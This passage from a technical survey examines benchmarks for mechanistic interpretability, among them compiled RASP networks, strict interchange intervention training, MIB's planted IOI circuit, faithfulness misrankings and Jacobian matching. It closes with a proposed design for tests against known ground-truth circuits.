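where $f$ and $\hat f_W$ are the outputs of the original and compressed networks, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_{W,i}$ are their activations at layer $i$. The network that counts "x" shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

After compression, a network compiled from a sorting program still sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, even though the loss penalised differences at every layer. The original network records where a number should go with one dimension per position, so the third of four positions is $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. The compressed network seems to store the position as a single number instead. The compiler's labels no longer described the compressed network exactly, so it could not serve as a test case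 whose mechanism is fully known.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues choose the circuit first and then train a transformer to implement it. Their method extends *interchange intervention training* (IIT), which turns the usual test of causal abstraction into a training objective. Let $V$ be a variable of the algorithm $H$, and let $\Pi$ be the part of the network $N$ that should hold it. For a base input $b$ and a counterfactual input $c$, training minimises

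$$\mathrm{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow V(c)}(b),\; N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\big).$$

IIT never intervenes on the parts of the network that have no variable assigned to them, so those parts can carry a second computation. Suppose a network should compute $3x + 2$ in a node $A$, but its output is the sum of three nodes, $A = 3x + 2$, $B = x$ and $C = -x$. When $x = 1$, the output is 5. Setting $A$ to the value it takes when $x = 5$ changes the output to $17 + 1 - 1 = 17$, as the algorithm predicts. But setting $B$ to its value for $x = 5$ changes the output to $5 + 5 - 1 = 9$, although $B$ should have no effect.

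*Strict IIT* adds a penalty for this. For every node $U$ outside the circuit, it also minimises

$$\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow U(c)}(b)\big),$$

where $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. In the example, swapping $B$ gives 9 instead of 5, so training would push the network to stop using $B$ in this way.

The benchmark contains 86 small transformers trained with strict IIT. Of these, 85 implement RASP programs and one implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until every interchange intervention on the validation data had the predicted effect. When they trained networks on the same tasks with ordinary IIT, nodes outside the circuit often affected the output. In the strict versions, replacing the activations of such nodes with those from another input, or with averages, had little or no effect on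 the output.

Setting the same nodes to zero did affect the output. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A node with a constant output could explain the result. Suppose $A = 3x$ and a node $B$ outside the circuit always outputs 2. Replacing $B$'s activation with its average or with its activation on another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes the 2. Whether $B$ is part of the mechanism then depends on whether we count constants.

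Because the circuits were known, Gupta and colleagues could score methods on how well they find the true edges. They used the *AUROC*, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. If a method ranks five edges in the order true, false, true, false, false, five of the six true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random rankings average 0.5.

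The best methods were EAP-IG, the refined gradient method from the earlier benchmarks, and ACDC, which prunes edges by patching them, with no significant difference between the two. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing ($p \approx 0.0004$), which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand had not separated ACDC from subnetwork probing, but the test on known circuits showed that ACDC is better, at least for small networks.

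*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* extends the benchmark to explanations. The networks follow RASP programs, which provide a reference answer for what each component does. This makes it possible to check both whether a method has located a component and whether an agent describes its role correctly.

### When only part of the answer is known

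Researchers know some of the features to look for in a model trained on records of board games. The rules determine the position after every move, so researchers can list facts such as "there is a white knight on f3" and check whether each fact has a latent that fires exactly when it is true. These tests cover many features at once and use a network trained in the ordinary way.

However, the network may not represent the game in the terms its rules use. For example, it might store each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of white or black. An SAE that found those features would be correct but would score badly against the colour labels. The game record also doesn't show how the network computes the position or uses it to choose a move.

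A *supervised dictionary* uses labels to build the reference features. In the IOI task, the experimenter knows both names in every prompt and their order. The average activation on prompts where "Mary" comes first, minus the overall average, gives a candidate direction for "Mary is the first name". If changing activations along these directions changes the model's answer as predicted, the directions can serve as a standard for judging SAE latents. But this standard is an estimate, and other directions might pass the same intervention tests.

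The table compares what an experimenter knows in each case.

| Source of the known answer | Features | Variables | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network trained with strict IIT | No | For whole attention heads and MLPs | Between heads and MLPs |
| Board game | A list of candidates | No | No |
| Supervised dictionary | Estimates for labelled attributes | Partly, through interventions | No |
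| Synthetic activations | Yes | No | No |

Compiled networks give the most complete account of the mechanism but are the least realistic. Strict IIT determines how each head or MLP affects the rest of the network, but not which directions it uses.

### Finding true edges and reproducing behaviour

For the fifth network in MIB, Mueller and colleagues planted a simplified IOI circuit in a transformer with six layers and four heads per layer, then calculated the AUROC of several circuit-finding methods on it. The next table shows these results beside the same methods' CMD, the average distance from perfect faithfulness, on IOI in two ordinary models. A higher AUROC and a lower CMD are better.

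| Method | AUROC, planted network | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, counterfactual patches | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, average patches | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

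Exact edge patching patches each edge to measure the effect that EAP estimates with gradients. Its circuits for GPT-2 match the full network almost perfectly, but on the planted network it ranks the true edges worse than a random ordering does. The pattern is reversed for *information flow routes*, which scores an edge without intervening, by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input. It finds the planted edges about as well as EAP-IG over inputs, but on IOI its CMD is 0.75 in Gemma-2 and 0.83 in Llama-3.1, worse than the 0.69 and 0.74 of random circuits.

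Across all ten methods that Mueller and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between a good AUROC and a good CMD on GPT-2 is about zero. Without exact edge patching it rises to roughly 0.35. It is tempting to conclude that faithfulness has little to do with finding the right edges, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The two scores come from different networks. MIB reports no CMD for the planted network, so a method may simply work better on one network than on another. Exact edge patching has a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, although the task is the same.
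- Exact edge patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. They also note that it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together.
- There is only one planted network, and the scores are noisy. The random ranking got 0.44 as an average over three seeds, when the expected value is 0.5.

An AUROC of 0.28 is also odd, since reversing the ranking would give 0.72, which means the ranking contains information about the true edges. A score this low could occur if the method ranked edges by signed effect and many true edges had negative effects, which would put them at the bottom.

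The list of true edges may not be exact either. In the IOI network that Gupta and colleagues built, each circuit node corresponds to a whole layer. If MIB's version does the same, then training determined what each layer does, but not which of its four heads does it. Some of the edges listed as true might then carry no information, and a method would lose points for correctly leaving them out.

### Can faithfulness recognise a planted circuit?

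A better comparison would use both scores on the same network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) partly do this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They made damaged copies of the planted circuits in ten InterpBench networks by replacing some of each circuit's components with others from outside it, while keeping its size the same. They then checked whether the planted circuit scored better on faithfulness than the copies.

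Faithfulness here is the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the full network and the circuit, so higher means more similar. Geng and colleagues compare it with $Q$, the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the network. They always compute $Q$ by patching everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. A *misranking* occurs when, of two circuits, the one with the lower $Q$ has the higher faithfulness.

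Faithfulness did well when it used the same kind of patch, wrongly scoring a damaged copy above the planted circuit in 0% to 9.3% of comparisons, depending on the task. These copies were on average at most 0.34 percentage points worse than the planted circuit, so most of the mistakes were near ties.

The results were much worse when zeros replaced real activations. On one task, faithfulness wrongly ranked the damaged copy higher in 71.7% of comparisons, and the copies it ranked higher matched the network's answers 61 points less often on average. The planted circuits may explain some of this, since Gupta and colleagues had already found them unreliable under zero ablation.

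Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the artificial surroundings in which a circuit's faithfulness is measured. They selected 100 misranked pairs from circuits that automated methods had found in planted and ordinary networks, and restored some of the original signals from outside each circuit. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, including on new prompts. The result is good evidence that the surroundings contribute to the errors, but it doesn't show that they are the main cause, because the search could try up to 50 restorations per pair.

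Their results also give a reason to be cautious about $Q$. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, circuits found by EAP-IG agreed with the network more often on average than the planted circuit did, and on the tenth both scored 100%. On each of six tasks, EAP-IG returned 30 different circuits of the same size as the planted one, and their average agreement was 100% to two decimal places, although at most one of the 30 can be the planted circuit.

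The other 29 don't necessarily describe a different mechanism. InterpBench defines its circuits by their nodes, and Geng and colleagues converted them to edges by keeping every outgoing connection of each node. Many of these connections may be idle, and circuits that differ only in idle connections give the same explanation. Still, we can't infer from perfect agreement with the network's answers which edges the experimenter planted. In this study, a "better" circuit is one that reproduces behaviour better, whether or not it has the right edges.

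### The right outputs from a different computation

In Olah's toy model, a transcoder gave the same outputs as an absolute-value layer but used an extra unit that had memorised a repeated input. Olah compares the general problem to sorting, where many algorithms return the same list.

As a possible remedy, Olah discusses *Jacobian matching*. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of derivatives

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j},$$

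which records how much output $i$ changes when input $j$ changes slightly. Training would then penalise differences between the Jacobians of the layer and its replacement, as well as differences between their outputs.

A small case shows why this could work. Let the layer return $(|x_1|, |x_2|)$, and let the repeated input be $(1, 1)$. Suppose that on this input the transcoder has one active unit, which computes $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and writes along $(1, 1)$. Its output is $(1, 1)$, as it should be, but the Jacobians differ:

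$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $x_1$ rises to 1.1, the layer returns $(1.1, 1)$ and the transcoder returns $(1.1, 1.1)$. Changing the unit's weights can't fix this mismatch, because a single active unit always has a Jacobian of rank 1 and the layer's Jacobian has rank 2. To match the layer's Jacobian, the transcoder would need at least two active units on this input, so memorising the input would no longer improve sparsity.

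Jacobian matching can't detect every wrong mechanism, though. The absolute value can be written in two ways,

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x.$$

The first version has one unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. The second has a single unit and a direct linear connection. They have the same output for every $x$ and the same derivative everywhere except at zero, where neither has one. If the layer works in the first way and its replacement in the second, comparing their outputs and Jacobians won't reveal the difference. An experimenter would have to intervene on the units inside the layer to detect it.

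### What a direct test should contain

Barez and colleagues list tasks with ground-truth circuits and toy models with known mechanisms among the possible directions for shared benchmarks. Existing work includes many of the parts a direct test would need, but no benchmark described here combines them all. The table separates published work from proposals.

| Requirement | Published | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
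| Separate scores for features, variables and connections | Directions and firings in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso; edges in Gupta and colleagues | All three scores on the same network |
| Networks with equal behaviour and different mechanisms | Compiled, IIT and strict IIT versions of the same task in Gupta and colleagues | Pairs that differ in one known variable or connection |
| Interventions held out from fitting | New names in the hidden IOI test set of Mueller and colleagues | New kinds of intervention as well as new inputs |
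| A perfect answer and a random one | Oracle and random SAEs in Chanin; random circuits in Mueller and colleagues | Both anchors for every score |

Separate scores matter because a method can get the features right but the connections wrong, as in the Dallas example. Averaging the three scores could hide such errors, including the false shortcuts reported in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

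For connections, suppose a planted network has 100 possible edges, of which 8 are true. A method returns 10 edges, and 6 of them are correct. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75.$$

The method included four false edges and missed two true ones, so it classified 94 of the 100 possible edges correctly. Accuracy would be a poor summary of this result, because a method that returned no edges would classify 92 correctly.

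AUROC can also look too good when true edges are rare. If 8 of 10,000 edges are true and a method ranks 200 false edges above all 8, its AUROC is still 0.98, even though its top 200 edges are all false. It is therefore better to report precision and recall at the circuit size a researcher would use.

A benchmark is harder to pass by guessing a plausible algorithm if it includes pairs of networks that behave the same but use different algorithms. For example, two networks might both return the largest of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. The first calculates $\max(a, b)$ and compares the result with $c$, while the second calculates $\max(b, c)$ and compares the result with $a$. Both return 5 on $(2, 5, 3)$. If we replace each network's intermediate value on that input with the one it calculates on $(9, 1, 4)$, the first should return 9 and the second should return 4.

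If two networks use different mechanisms, a method that gives the same account of both must be wrong about at least one, even if that account predicts their ordinary outputs well. Strict IIT could be used to train two networks of the same size, one for each mechanism. The benchmark would then count a pair as solved only if the method described both networks correctly.

Another problem is that methods such as DAS learn from the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. Holding out some interventions guards against this. For example, a test could let a method learn from swaps of single variables, then score it on swaps of two variables at once. The planted algorithm gives the expected result in both cases, so the experimenter doesn't need to collect new labels.

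Before using a new kind of intervention, the experimenter should check that the planted network responds to it as the algorithm predicts. If it doesn't, as with the InterpBench circuits under zero ablation, a method can score badly even when it finds the correct account.

This is also the main reason to include a perfect answer as an anchor. When Chanin tested a perfect SAE on a synthetic version of spurious correlation removal, it scored below several trained ones, which revealed a fault in the metric. The random answer sets the other end of the scale. In the example with 100 edges, choosing 10 at random would find 0.8 true edges on average, for a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.10. Any score $s$ can then be placed between the anchors:

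$$\frac{s - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{perfect}} - s_{\text{random}}}.$$

This changes the precision from 0.60 to 0.57 and the recall from 0.75 to 0.72. Ten edges chosen at random would include six or more true ones only about five times in a million, so the method clearly does better than chance, even though four of its ten edges are wrong.

### How far the results carry over

One objection to planted mechanisms is that they are too tidy, which is plainly true of compiled networks. Gupta and colleagues checked networks trained with strict IIT for the same problem. In one example, the weights were distributed much more like those of an ordinary network than a compiled network's weights were. They also ran ACDC on 11 tasks and removed the components it rejected. The strict IIT networks were closer than the compiled networks to ordinary networks in how this affected accuracy.

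These checks are encouraging, but they are proxies for realism, and the "ordinary" networks in the comparison had learned the same small tasks. Each benchmark network performs only one task and has few features, so it has little need for superposition, which is why Gupta and colleagues chose not to test SAEs on these networks. They suggest training networks that implement many circuits at once, and assigning variables to subspaces instead of whole heads, which would also provide known features.

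Training may also leave a second mechanism beside the planted one. Strict IIT removes second mechanisms that ordinary interchange interventions can detect, but it makes nodes outside the planted mechanism irrelevant only on the inputs and interventions used in training. It would never penalize a backup that takes over only when a component is set to zero. If a method found that backup, the benchmark would count a correct finding as an error.

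Even without a backup, one network can fit several descriptions, and Barez and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all. For a planted network, it seems reasonable to say only that the planted algorithm is correct at the level of heads and MLPs, for the interventions the experimenter has checked. A benchmark can grade claims at that level without assuming that there is only one correct description at every level.

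The hardest question is whether results on these small networks apply to language models. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis and argue that methods that fail on it won't work on the most advanced models. This argument, like the one for synthetic activations, holds only if the small networks are no harder to interpret than real ones in any other respect.

Results for gradient methods give reason to doubt this. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every intervention succeeded, and they suggest that the small gradients could explain why plain EAP did badly. EAP's results also vary a lot between planted networks. Geng and colleagues found that its circuits agreed with the network on 26% and 59% of answers on two InterpBench tasks, and on more than 95% on the other eight. On MIB's planted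 network, EAP did about as well as EAP-IG over inputs. A failure on one planted network may therefore be due to how that network was trained.

Success on planted networks may not carry over to ordinary models either. Geng and colleagues measured a misranking rate of 8.7% on InterpBench and 18.0% on ordinary language models among circuits found by automated methods, using activations from other prompts in both cases. The planted networks were easier on this measure, though the tasks and models also differ. Information flow routes may be another example, since they found planted edges well but did badly on ordinary models. We can't tell whether the method stopped working there or CMD scored it too low, because nobody knows the true edges in those models.

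Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar, not full validation. Such tests would be more informative if researchers varied the networks. If the same methods kept working best as the networks became larger, performed more tasks and stored more features in superposition, researchers would have more reason to expect those methods to work best on a language model too.
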